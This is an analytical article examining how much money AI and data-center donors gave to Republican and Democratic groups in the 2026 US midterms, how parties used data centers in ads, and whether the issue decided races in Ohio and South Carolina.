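MAGA Inc. would have been the richest super PAC in the country even without that money, though it is a large contribution for one industry. Companies gave MAGA Inc. $120.6 million, of which only $6 million came from Big Tech and AI firms. Crypto companies gave $56.2 million, and UnitedHealthcare gave as much as Tools for Humanity. The businesswoman Diane Hendricks gave $25 million, the same amount as the Brockmans.

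Most of the money was also still unspent. Moore reported that MAGA Inc. held $312.3 million at the end of March, so the AI donors' gifts had done little for any Senate candidate by then.

Senate Leadership Fund relied far less on the tracked AI donors. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* reports that the fund received $70.74 million, about 28 percent of its receipts, from its dark money affiliate, One Nation, between January 2025 and June 2026. The fund had therefore raised roughly $250 million in total. The $1.75 million from Andreessen Horowitz's circle was 0.7 percent of that, and would have paid for about half a percent of the eight-state campaign the fund announced in April.

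Other people paid for most of that campaign. Moore's list of the fund's largest donors through March starts with Miriam Adelson, a casino owner and supporter of Israel, who gave $30 million. The investor Paul Singer gave $14.5 million and Musk gave $10 million. Together, the three gave 31 percent of the $175.4 million the fund had raised by then.

One Nation doesn't have to name its donors, so its transfers could include more technology money. If a tenth of them came from AI donors, the industry's share of Senate Leadership Fund's receipts would rise from 0.7 to about 3.5 percent. No evidence supports that fraction or any other. Because of this possibility, 0.7 percent is best treated as a minimum, but the industry would be a minor donor even under a generous guess.

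The tracked donors' share of the NRSC's income is harder to calculate exactly. They gave the committee $1.08 million, less than 3 percent of the at least $42 million it spent on coordinated advertising and other help for Senate candidates in July and August 2026. Their share of its income over two years was almost certainly smaller.

The tech industry did not bankroll any of the three groups in the usual sense of supplying most of the money, or at least enough that the recipient could not have managed without it. The word comes closest to fitting MAGA Inc., but even there it would be a large exaggeration.

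### Before and after August 2026

In mid-August 2026, the NRSC warned AI companies about data centers and called them "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" (Isenstadt 2026, *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*). That description suggests few people had expected data centers to matter, so fear of a voter backlash over them is an unlikely reason for a gift to MAGA Inc. eleven months earlier.

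Every reliably dated gift in the table came before the memo. Of the roughly $55 million listed, all but the NRSC's $600,200 from other tracked donors had arrived by April 2026. The largest gift was made in September 2025, when Heatmap's most recent poll had shown voters evenly divided on having a data center nearby.

Public Citizen's figures stop in March. The tracker's totals for Senate Leadership Fund and its Democratic counterpart were the same to the dollar on July 9 and November 22, which suggests that White's data for those groups end before August. National Memo could have drawn on gifts reported through mid-October, and the December 3 reports cover later dates, so later donations could add to the table.

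These contributions would have to be very large for the headline to be accurate. Donors would have had to give the three groups about another $55 million by mid-October for half of the industry's money to have come after the August memo. The Brockmans are the most obvious source of that much money, but they don't seem to have given any of it, since Everything PR News still listed only their 2025 gifts on November 16.

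The gifts of March 2026 fit the headline somewhat better. By then polls had begun to show majorities against local data centers, and some candidates had won elections on the issue. Andreessen and Horowitz could have had this in mind when they gave $1.5 million to Senate Leadership Fund, but AI regulation seems the more likely reason. A month earlier they had given $25 million to Leading the Future, whose stated concern was AI regulation and which had the same allies in the Senate as Senate Leadership Fund.

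The choice of recipients is also hard to explain as a response to the backlash. A donor worried about data centers in the Senate elections would have had good reason to help Jon Husted, whose Ohio race the NRSC considered the most exposed, but the tracker does not list him among those who received more than $105,000. It lists seven other Republican senators above that amount, led by Dan Sullivan of Alaska with $231,300 and Susan Collins of Maine with $214,644, and two Democrats, Mark Warner of Virginia and Jon Ossoff of Georgia.

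The industry did spend some money responding to the backlash, including on Build American AI's image campaign and the October ads from its super PAC, Building the Future. That money went through the industry's own organizations, where donors could decide what the ads would say. The headline would have been more accurate about those organizations than about the three Republican groups.

### Senate Democrats received nearly as much

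Each party has a super PAC and a party committee devoted to Senate races. The Democratic equivalents of Senate Leadership Fund and the NRSC are Senate Majority PAC (SMP) and the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee (DSCC). The same tracker, using the same definition of the industry, gives these totals.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | $1,750,000 | $2,051,000 |
| Party committee | $1,079,734 | $703,400 |
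| Total | $2,829,734 | $2,754,400 |
| Super PAC's share from tracked AI donors | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The parties' totals differ by only about $75,000. The June share for SMP, the Democrats' Senate super PAC, is based on an estimate that it had raised about $174 million by then. Issue One reported that $61 million from an affiliated nonprofit made up about 35 percent of SMP's receipts. Measured at the end of March, when SMP's receipts totaled $116 million according to Issue One, the shares would be 1.8 percent for SMP and 1.0 percent for the Republican super PAC. On both dates, AI donors provided a slightly larger share of SMP's receipts than of the Republican super PAC's.

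Some donors gave to both parties. Donors connected to Andreessen Horowitz gave the DSCC $188,600, about 27 percent of the committee's total, but they gave the NRSC two and a half times as much.

Both parties' super PACs also took large sums from undisclosed donors. Issue One's figures only partly support its claim that Republicans have abused secret contributions "significantly more." The Republican House and Senate super PACs received 58 percent of the secret money and 58 percent of all the money, so they relied on secret money no more than the Democratic groups did. In the Senate, the Democratic group relied on it more than the Republican one.

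The near tie between the parties disappears when other groups are counted. One Team Senate Majority, which supports Senate Republicans, received $964,700 from tracked donors. Adding it puts Republicans ahead by more than a third, though this counts some dollars twice if the group passed any of that money to the NRSC. Adding Musk's $10 million for Senate Leadership Fund would give Republicans more than four times the Democrats' total. Adding MAGA Inc. would give them more than 15 times as much, even without Musk's money.

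MAGA Inc. is a Republican group that could spend on Senate races, so it belongs in any account of which party the industry's donors favored. It fits less well in a comparison of Senate groups, because it also spends on House races and doesn't have to spend on the Senate. National Memo could fairly call the industry's largest donors Republican donors in this cycle. But for the two groups that exist only to win Senate seats, the record shows that AI donors gave modest and almost equal sums to both parties.

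Two groups supporting House Republicans received more than twice as much AI money as Senate Leadership Fund and the NRSC combined. Grow the Majority, a fundraising committee led by House Speaker Mike Johnson, received $3.9 million from tracked donors, and Congressional Leadership Fund received nearly $2.7 million. The two Senate groups together received 1.4 percent of the more than $207 million in AI money in the tracker.

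### Wider and narrower definitions

National Memo referred to "data center proponents," which could cover an AI laboratory, a chipmaker, an electric utility or a gas company. The industry's share of the money rises as the definition widens.

| Who counts | MAGA Inc. | Senate Leadership Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech and AI companies only | $6 million (2%) | At most about $2 million (1%) |
| The tracker's AI companies and people | About $42 million (12%) | $1.75 million (0.7%) |
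| The same, plus Musk | About $47 million (14%) | $11.75 million (5%) |
| The same, plus crypto donors | Roughly $125 million (over a third) | At least $13 million (5%) |

Of the three groups, crypto makes the greatest difference to MAGA Inc. The crypto *Beneficiaries* page on Tech Influence Watch lists $87 million under Trump, more than twice the AI figure. The two figures overlap because Andreessen Horowitz invests in both industries and Tools for Humanity combines them. Adding the figures together would therefore overstate the total by at least $6 million and perhaps $11 million.

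Crypto money could arguably be included, because mining digital currency takes large buildings full of computers, and some companies that built them for mining now rent computing power for AI. But most crypto donors have obvious reasons of their own for supporting Trump, who has promoted their industry, so counting all their money as data center money would produce a large total with little meaning.

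The same difficulty arises with energy and finance donors. Moore found that fossil fuel donors had given at least $28.8 million to the Republican House and Senate super PACs by March, about a tenth of what the two had raised. Some of those donors will sell gas to power data centers, but they would probably have supported Republicans anyway. Stephen Schwarzman gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in December 2025, according to CNN (2026). He runs Blackstone, which is a major owner of data centers but also has many other investments.

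A wide definition of data center money can include donations from energy suppliers. On June 30, 2026, SAGO Energy gave $100,000 to a joint fundraising committee that divides its money among Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's Senate campaign, his leadership PAC and the NRSC. SAGO's owner supplies energy to data centers, so NOTUS's *Ken Paxton’s Political Operation Rakes In Data Center Donations* counts the gift as data center money. NOTUS also notes that the gift may have broken the ban on corporate contributions to candidates. Only part of the $100,000 could have reached the NRSC, however, and a supplier's interest in selling power is different from a technology company's interest in getting permission to build.

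White's definition counts all money from AI companies and their people as industry money, whatever policy the donor supports. The tracker therefore includes Anthropic, and it describes Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network, as supporting candidates who favor the AI industry. PaidForPolitics lists the same PAC among the groups that want stronger regulation. The $207 million total measures what people in the industry spent, not support for data centers.

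### Why the donors gave

The committees explained their fundraising without mentioning data centers. *Trump-aligned super PAC enters 2026 midterms with nearly $300M war chest* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that MAGA Inc. said its money would help candidates who back Trump's "America First agenda," beginning with border security. Senate Leadership Fund and its affiliates said they raised a record $180 million in 2025, and their executives credited Senate Majority Leader John Thune's leadership (Washington Free Beacon, *Thune-Aligned Super PAC Sets Off-Year Fundraising Record With $180 Million Haul*). The super PAC's receipts for the year account for only $103.5 million of that (FEC, 2026). Most of the rest presumably went to affiliates that don't name their donors.

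Fundraisers routinely credit their leaders, so these statements are weak evidence of what the donors wanted. Brockman was more informative, and in effect cited access to government as a reason for giving. In a post explaining his and his wife's contributions, he said they reflected support for policies that advance innovation and for "constructive dialogue between government and the technology sector," The Independent reported.

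The desire for access also explains why some companies gave to both parties. The crypto exchange Coinbase and the betting company FanDuel each gave $500,000 to each of the four super PACs allied with the parties' leaders in the House and Senate. A company that gives equally to both sides can't expect to change which one wins, but it can expect access to both. Andreessen Horowitz may have had a similar purpose in giving to both the NRSC and the DSCC, although the firm's people clearly preferred Republicans.

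Moore (2025), in *Trump's Corporate Favor Factory*, looked at more than 150 top donors to the inauguration and to Trump's White House ballroom and catalogued the government favors they received that year. The list shows why a company might think a donation worthwhile, but it can't show that a donation caused a favor, because large companies have so much business before the government that many would have received something anyway. The ballroom also gave companies a way to please Trump without giving to MAGA Inc., which may be one reason so few of the biggest names in technology are among the super PAC's donors.

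The advocacy group Tech Oversight says the Trump administration has dropped or settled major investigations of Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, and calls the arrangement "pay-to-play." The companies had reason to want such treatment, but some got little of it. The Federal Trade Commission took Meta to trial in an antitrust case in April 2025, three months after the company gave $1 million for the inauguration. That September, Amazon settled with the commission for $2.5 billion over how it enrolled customers in Prime.

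Antitrust is also a weak explanation for the gifts in the table. The companies most exposed to it are nearly absent, while the largest donors were a couple from OpenAI and two venture capitalists who often complain about the dominance of larger technology companies. Amazon, Google and the others mostly used lobbyists. According to an Issue One analysis cited by Tech Oversight, 11 technology and AI companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. That is seven times what all tracked AI donors had given Senate Leadership Fund and the NRSC.

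Tax savings also do not easily explain the donations. The known money came mainly from people whose firms are not the largest buyers of servers, including venture capital firms, which have few servers to deduct. The largest buyers benefited most from the 2025 tax law and had a reason to keep Republicans in control of the Senate to prevent its repeal.

Andreessen and Horowitz's crypto giving is nearly impossible to separate from their AI giving. White's tracker of AI donors includes $23.8 million for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, and her crypto list includes $50 million for Leading the Future, an AI super PAC. Most of the money in each figure came from their firm, Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's $1.75 million for Senate Leadership Fund could have been meant to help either industry, or simply to win favor with the Republican leaders who schedule Senate votes.

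The Brockmans' money is easier to interpret. They gave equal sums to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future on the same day, ten weeks after the Senate refused to override state AI laws. Trump was the most powerful politician who still wanted to override those laws, and he signed his order against them that December.

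## The House Democratic super PAC's ads and donors, October 2026

The day after National Memo published its article about Republican groups, Shaw reported in the investigative outlet Sludge that House Majority PAC (HMP) had taken more than $10 million from donors tied to data center construction. HMP took the money in the same weeks it attacked Republicans over the industry.

HMP could raise data centers in many House races. E&E News' *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* reported that 40 of the 69 competitive House districts had a data center planned or under construction. Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, said in a report carried by MPR News (2026) that the issue lets Republicans campaign against big corporations and lets Democrats raise environmental concerns as well as costs.

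### The ads

In its first data center ad, released on September 22, HMP called Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin "Data Center Derrick" and said he had taken tens of thousands of dollars from the industry. A data center is planned in his district, according to Roll Call (2026). The sum is not unusual for a member of Congress, since three company PACs giving the legal maximum could supply $30,000 in one cycle.

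HMP then ran ads against Representatives Bill Huizenga of Michigan, Mike Lawler of New York and Mike Turner of Ohio, and against Republican candidates in Montana, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas.

According to HMP, Huizenga had received almost $200,000 from "data center interests" by the time he supported a tax break for data center developers. The total depends on which donors HMP counted. The PAC of DTE Energy, a Michigan utility, gave Huizenga $58,500 in 35 gifts between 2010 and 2024, according to the FEC data in ProPublica's *PAC Contributions*. If HMP counted utilities, as it did in Ohio, DTE could account for 29 percent of the $200,000, and some of its gifts would predate the backlash by more than a decade.

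The tax break is evidently the 2025 tax law's immediate deduction for equipment. The Democratic Governors Association's *New Protect Our Wisconsin Ad Highlights Congressman Tom Tiffany’s Record* put the law's value to data center operators at $68 billion. But the deduction isn't specific to data centers. Even Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who wants to end such benefits for data centers, called them "existing investment incentives in the tax code as they apply to data centers" in a Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper. HMP's reference to developers is also imprecise, since the deduction generally excludes buildings.

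Party loyalty explains Huizenga's vote better than money from data center interests does, although the ad suggests that the money influenced him by putting it before the vote. Nearly every House Republican voted for the law, and every Democrat in both chambers voted against it, as the NRCC, the House Republicans' party committee, pointed out in *McDonald Rivet is Misleading Michigan Voters… Again*, an attack on one of those Democrats. Huizenga would almost certainly have voted the same way without the money.

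### Checking the claim about Merrin

HMP's Ohio ads targeted Derek Merrin, a former state representative who was challenging longtime Democratic Rep. Marcy Kaptur in the Toledo area. HMP had planned $3 million in ads for the district, according to Signal Ohio. HMP said Merrin took money from FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and from data center developers, then voted for corporate handouts.

Ties to FirstEnergy are politically damaging in Ohio. The company gave about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, who became speaker of the Ohio House and pushed through a $1.3 billion rescue of the company's nuclear plants. Householder is serving 20 years in federal prison for the scheme.

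These gifts are in Ohio's records, not the FEC's, because Merrin was a state legislator. The DCCC, the Democrats' House party committee, compiled them in a public file, *Derek Merrin (OH-09) Research Report*, which counts just over $23,000 from sources "linked" to FirstEnergy.

| Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Growth & Opportunity PAC | $9,909 | Mailings the PAC bought to support Merrin |
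| Householder's campaign | $7,708 | Donation |
| American Electric Power's PACs | $2,500 | Donations |
| FirstEnergy's PAC | $1,500 | Donations |
| PAC of the law firm Calfee, Halter & Griswold | $1,500 | Donations |

FirstEnergy's own PAC supplied only about 6 percent of the total. The mailings are also connected to the company, since FirstEnergy funded the group that was paying for the PAC that sent them. The DCCC seems to include American Electric Power (AEP), a different utility, because it paid $19 million to settle a federal investigation into its own part in the scandal.

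The claim about FirstEnergy is accurate. Its PAC gave Merrin $1,000 in 2016 and $500 in 2017, and he voted for the nuclear plant rescue in July 2019. *The Case Against Derek Merrin*, a DCCC memo (Vashi, 2026), says he never returned the money. In 2021 he voted against expelling Householder from the legislature. But the rescue had nothing to do with data centers.

The claim about data center developers is weaker. Henry (2026) reported in *Ohio’s 9th Congressional district race*, for the Ohio Capital Journal, that Merrin did vote for Ohio's data center tax breaks in 2017. The related donations Henry found were $1,000 from AEP in 2021 and $500 from the telecommunications company Windstream in 2022, both years after the vote. AEP had received data center tax breaks and Windstream listed eight data center locations in Ohio, but neither is mainly a developer.

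The DCCC's file lists two earlier AEP gifts, $500 in October 2016 and $1,000 in June 2017, so some of the utility's money arrived before or around the time of the vote. HMP may also have counted other donors. But HMP put FirstEnergy and data centers in the same sentence, which made a small set of gifts, some of them given after the vote, sound like part of Ohio's worst bribery case.

Kaptur would fail the same test. Dominion Energy's *2025 PAC Contributions* (2025) lists a $1,500 contribution from the company's PAC to her campaign on February 26, 2025, the same amount FirstEnergy's PAC gave Merrin. Dominion is a utility based in Virginia, the state with the most data centers. Kaptur has nevertheless criticized data centers for draining communities' power and water, and wants the companies to pay for both.

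### What counts as a financial tie

The Microsoft director, the AMD chief executive and the Texas developer among HMP's donors have different interests in data centers. The developer needs land, power and permits for a particular site. AMD sells data center chips, so its chief executive gains from construction almost anywhere. The Microsoft director helps oversee one of the largest data center builders, but Microsoft has many other businesses. The director may also have made a fortune elsewhere.

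Shaw also counts investors, which is the loosest part of the definition because anyone who owns a broad stock fund has some financial tie to data centers. A useful count would include only investors whose stake is above a set minimum.

The $10 million was a small part of House Majority PAC's budget. It would have paid for about 4 percent of the $272 million in television and digital ads that the group reserved in its first round, according to *HMP's 2026 "Go Big" Press Release*.

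The $10 million had arrived by October 14, the cutoff for the reports available to Shaw. If most of it came after September 22, the donors could have seen HMP attacking the industry before they gave. Data centers were already a major campaign issue, which they had not been when the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc.

Other Democratic groups took money that would meet Shaw's definition. Two groups, Majority Democrats and The Bench, had raised more than $8 million by April, most of it from Tench Coxe, a director of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Stephen Mandel, a hedge fund manager, according to a news report quoted by Bridget Brink's campaign. Brink was running in a Democratic primary for a Michigan House seat. The Bench gave $750,000 to a PAC that ran ads against her to help another candidate, but a third candidate, the data center critic William Lawrence, won the nomination.

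### The same rule for both parties

Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, uses a narrower definition than Shaw's because it excludes personal gifts that seem unrelated to the donor's industry role. HMP is not among the recipients the tracker lists, the smallest of which received $105,672.

| AI donors' gifts, by White's count | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| House super PAC | $2,661,500 | Less than $106,000 |
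| House party committee | $551,550 | $612,925 |

By this count, the House Republicans' super PAC received at least 25 times as much as HMP. If HMP's total were Shaw's $10 million instead of White's figure, HMP would be ahead by nearly four to one. Neither ratio is reliable, because the tracker may be missing late gifts to both parties and the second ratio also mixes two definitions.

Shaw's rule would also raise the Republican totals. It would clearly include Elon Musk. His gifts bring the total for Senate Leadership Fund to $11.75 million, slightly above Shaw's minimum for HMP, and the total for MAGA Inc. to about $47 million.

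HMP's own rule is even broader, because its ads cite a utility's donations in their case against a candidate. If energy companies count, the $25 million connected with Energy Transfer could count too, which would bring MAGA Inc.'s total to about $72 million. The NRSC's total would also rise, since Dominion's PAC gave it $30,000 on one day in January 2025.

This wider count would also include money for Democrats. Six Ohio utilities gave more than $2 million to the two parties' governors' associations after January 2025, according to the Energy and Policy Institute. Utilities need decisions from whoever holds office, so they have reason to give to both parties.

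### The charge of hypocrisy

In its ads, HMP presents donations as evidence of whom a politician serves, and critics can apply the same standard to HMP. The $10 million it accepted is 50 times what it says Huizenga received and more than 6,000 times what FirstEnergy's PAC gave Merrin. HMP took the money while running the ads, so it knew how voters might see the donation. It is also allied with the leaders who would decide which data center bills reached the House floor under a Democratic majority, so a donor hoping to influence those bills would have few better places to give.

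HMP's defenders can reasonably reply that the donors helped pay for ads that made their own industry less popular, which makes it less likely that they gave to protect it. Wealthy people in technology may want a Democratic House for reasons unrelated to data centers and tolerate the ads. On this view, members should be judged by their votes, and no Democrat voted for the tax break that HMP attacks.

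That vote is only limited evidence of a difference between the parties, because the tax break was one part of a large budget law that also cut Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Democrats would have opposed the law even without the equipment provision. The House vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act was nearly unanimous, so it doesn't show a difference either. As Axios noted in August, candidates' positions on data centers did not divide neatly by party, and the White House also wanted companies to cover their own costs.

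Wyden's white paper is better evidence for the defense because it specifically concerns data centers. He proposed ending their tax incentives and imposing a new tax on them to help pay for higher energy prices, strained resources and lost jobs. On the other side, Shaw reported on October 14 that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, held millions of dollars in data center stocks while helping negotiate a bill to limit states' water-quality reviews and court challenges to energy projects. Neither senator's conduct shows what HMP's donors received in return for their contributions.

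The defense also undermines the half of HMP's case that relies on donations. If $10 million doesn't prove that House Democrats serve the industry, then $1,500 doesn't prove that Merrin does. The charge of hypocrisy would have had little force if HMP had criticized Republicans' votes without mentioning their donors. Because HMP made donations the issue, the charge is fair, but it gives voters no reason to think that the two parties would regulate data centers the same way.

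### Tomorrow Together

In September 2026, Democratic strategists Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy started Tomorrow Together, a super PAC that attacked Republicans over AI as well as data centers. Flaherty had run digital strategy for Joe Biden, and Ganapathy had been a communications director for Bernie Sanders. According to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), which relied on reporting by Politico, they spent $4 million on their first campaign, against four House Republicans in close races: Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Tom Barrett of Michigan.

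The group warned in some ads that chatbots could "groom" children and criticized the Republicans for blocking state safety laws. In others it linked their votes to data centers, job losses and "the end of the world." In the founders' polling, banning state AI rules was less popular than building data centers. Flaherty called the campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy."

The accusation about state laws comes from a vote on May 22, 2025, when the House passed its first version of the budget bill, which included the moratorium on state AI regulation. The four Republicans voted for that version, but the Senate removed the moratorium, so it never blocked any state law. It is also hard to infer a member's view of one provision from a vote on such a large bill. Bob Harvie, a Pennsylvania Democrat, used the same vote against Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, who later voted against the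 final law because of its Medicaid cuts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The moratorium's connection to data centers is less certain. Center for American Progress Action argues in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* that the moratorium would have stopped communities from restricting AI data centers. The Inquirer describes the moratorium as a ban on regulating AI systems and models. A court might not have treated a county's refusal to allow a data center as regulation of an AI system.

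At least two of the four targets had also acted against the industry. Bresnahan had a bill to limit developers' lawsuits, and Barrett attacked "big tech billionaires" and introduced a bill to preserve local control, according to Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026). When Lawrence, Barrett's opponent, tried to tie him to a proposed data center in Mason, Michigan, a columnist in Jewish World Review called the links "tenuous, at best." Lawrence's campaign had relied on Barrett's budget vote and donations from utilities, evidence much like what HMP used elsewhere.

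Tomorrow Together then entered the Senate elections with $2.5 million in ads against Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). This campaign and the group's earlier one add up to the $6.5 million in midterm spending reported in ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). The two campaigns probably also account for most of the attacks on Republicans that Rouhandeh counted and PaidForPolitics did not.

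Raw Story and ABC News identify the group's founders but not its donors. The group must name its donors in its FEC reports, unless the money came through a dark money group. A group can oppose the industry's agenda and still receive money from the industry, as the Public First network did from Anthropic.

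## The election results and what the money achieved, November and December 2026

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. Republicans had held the Senate 53–47 before the election. Two days later, Democrats were on track for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 of the 435 House seats, according to *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

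In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted. CNN called the race when Brown led by 1.9 points with 88 percent of the expected vote counted (Stevenson, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*, 2026). By November 8 his lead had grown to about five points (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1998.

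At least three House Republicans whom House Majority PAC (HMP) had attacked over data centers lost their seats: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Mike Lawler of New York. In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti, who had also run an ad about data centers, unseated Rob Bresnahan.

Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) called all three states data center hot spots and noted that the winners had taken a hard line on the industry.

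### Win rates

*The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, lists how each group's candidates and targets did in the general election.

| Group | What it wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Lighter AI rules | Its candidates lost all 3 races that Gage calls competitive |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Lighter AI rules | 3 of 3 Senate candidates lost |
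| Public First's Democratic arm | Stronger AI rules | 4 of 4 named candidates won |
| Public First's Republican arm | Stronger AI rules | 1 of 5 named candidates won |
| Tomorrow Together | To defeat friends of the industry | 6 of 6 targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | To make AI money "toxic" | 5 of 5 targets lost |

Public First is the most informative case because its two arms had the same parent and policy goal, yet the Democrats it backed won and nearly all the Republicans lost. A candidate's party evidently mattered far more than the group's help.

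The combined record of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, whose targets lost in 11 of 11 cases, is weak evidence that their ads worked. Both groups attacked Husted, so the list contains ten people, and nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If each of the ten had a 90 percent chance of losing without the ads, and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 35 percent of the time. In a wave, that would happen more often, because candidates of one party tend to lose together. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. The tenth target, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the wave can't explain his defeat.

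Leading the Future's record depends on which races count as competitive. Gage lists three losses: Graham, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counted only Graham's race as competitive. The network also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who beat a Republican supported by Public First. If that race was also competitive, adding it to Gage's three losses makes the record one win in four.

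Most of the candidates backed by Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, were already favored to win, which raised its success rate. The group boasted that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, most of them primaries. About half of its $154.5 million was spent backing losers.

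The share of money spent on winners, like the number of winning candidates, is a limited measure of what the groups achieved. PaidForPolitics reports that in races already called, 69 percent of the money from groups favoring lighter AI regulation went to the winning side, compared with 77 percent for groups favoring stronger regulation. Those figures cover only $6.8 million and $1.1 million in spending, respectively, and leave out the primaries, where both sides spent most of their money.

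If the count also includes the New York primary in which groups spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores and $15.0 million for him, the shares become about 86 percent for the lighter-regulation groups and 5 percent for their opponents. Calling Bores's defeat a win for the lighter-regulation groups is generous, though, because the seat went to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan pointed out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

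Direct donations show the same weakness. Citation Needed lists 20 candidates who received money from AI companies and their people in races with no AI super PAC spending. Fourteen of them were in general elections that had been decided, and 11 won. But all 11 were in races that the Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive elections are, had rated solid or likely for their party. The three losers were Republicans in races rated as toss-ups or as at least leaning Democratic. In North Carolina, donors gave to both candidates, $99,500 to Roy Cooper and $37,000 to Michael Whatley, so one win and one loss were guaranteed.

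The AI groups mostly avoided the elections that could have changed who controlled Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked their spending and described them as changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to a summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future had $34 million in cash at that point and finished the election with a little over $20 million. Saving the Republican Senate majority was probably not its main goal, since it left that much unspent while its party allies lost the chamber.

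### Ohio

Data centers decided the Ohio race only if they moved enough votes to cover Brown's five-point margin. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so about 2.5 percent of voters, or one in forty, would have had to choose Brown over Husted because of data centers. That share is small enough that nobody can rule out that data centers decided the race.

But a national swing toward Democrats similar to the one in 2018 could have elected Brown without any local issue. Brown lost to Bernie Moreno by 3.6 points in 2024 and won by five in 2026, a swing of 8.6 points. When Democrats last gained about 40 House seats, in 2018, the national House vote moved roughly 10 points toward them compared with 2016. The comparison is rough because district maps have changed since then.

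Results in other states support the same conclusion. Democrats also won Republican Senate seats in South Carolina, Kansas, Texas and Iowa, which Trump had carried in 2024 by about 18, 16, 14 and 13 points. Ohio should have been the easiest of the five for a Democrat to win, because Trump's margin there was only 11 points and Brown was a three-term former senator. The other four states are an imperfect control group because candidates fought over data centers in some of them too.

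The governor's race offers another test because the same electorate voted in it on the same day. Republican Vivek Ramaswamy also lost, to Amy Acton, even though he had promised to pause data center projects and carried much less of the blame than Husted for bringing the industry to Ohio.

A wider margin for Brown than for Acton would not measure the effect of data centers, because Brown regularly runs ahead of other Democrats. In 2024, when data centers were not a major issue, his margin in Ohio was 7.6 points better than Kamala Harris's. It would be very hard to separate any penalty for Husted's record from that personal advantage.

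People who followed the campaign emphasized different factors in the race. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election*, wrote that affordability and data center expansion had "played heavily." David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity, which had "given away the Republican advantage" in the state. These explanations can both be true, since an unpopular president may have made Ohio winnable, and Brown then needed something to say about Husted in particular.

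A Fox News poll in August had Brown ahead by 8 points, so Brown's lead did not grow between the summer, when the candidate's data center campaign was at its height, and election day. One poll can easily be off by several points, and Husted may have limited the damage by turning against the industry in those months. Still, the result gives no sign that the issue gained force after the summer.

### South Carolina

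The South Carolina result is better evidence of a problem specific to one candidate. Graham lost the seat because enough Republicans split their tickets. Alan Wilson, the Republican candidate for governor on the same ballot, was narrowly ahead on election night. Gioino (2026), in *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*, calculated that Graham's margin was roughly 10 points worse than Wilson's.

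The comparison removes much of the national swing, because voters unhappy with Trump could punish both Republicans. Any remaining difference in the results reflects whatever distinguished the two races, possibly including data centers. Graham supported expanding them, while Andrews wanted a two-year moratorium and said, "If a community says no, the answer is no," according to WSOC-TV.

Graham also had problems that Wilson did not. Trump had lobbied the governor to appoint her to her late brother's seat, although she was a political newcomer, and many in the party resented what they saw as nepotism. She won the nomination in a runoff against Representative Ralph Norman by less than 5 points, and some Republicans then organized a write-in campaign for Norman. Andrews, a pediatrician who rarely appeared with national Democrats, won the endorsements of two former governors.

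In October, CJ Westfall, a county Republican chairman, told CNN that Wilson would probably win by 10 to 12 points and Graham by 2 to 4, a gap of 6 to 10 points. Both Republicans did worse than that, but the gap between them was near the top of Westfall's range. Westfall made the forecast before the last weeks of AI advertising but well after Andrews had begun using the name "Data Center Darline," so it may already have reflected some damage from the issue.

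If Graham ran 10 points behind Wilson, the share of that gap that data centers would have to explain to have decided the race depends on Wilson's final margin. If Wilson won by 2 points, Graham lost by 8, and data centers would have to account for four-fifths of the gap. If Wilson won by 5, they would have to account for half. Even half seems like a lot, given the appointment, the runoff and the write-in campaign. Data centers probably hurt Graham, but the evidence doesn't show that they lost Republicans the seat.

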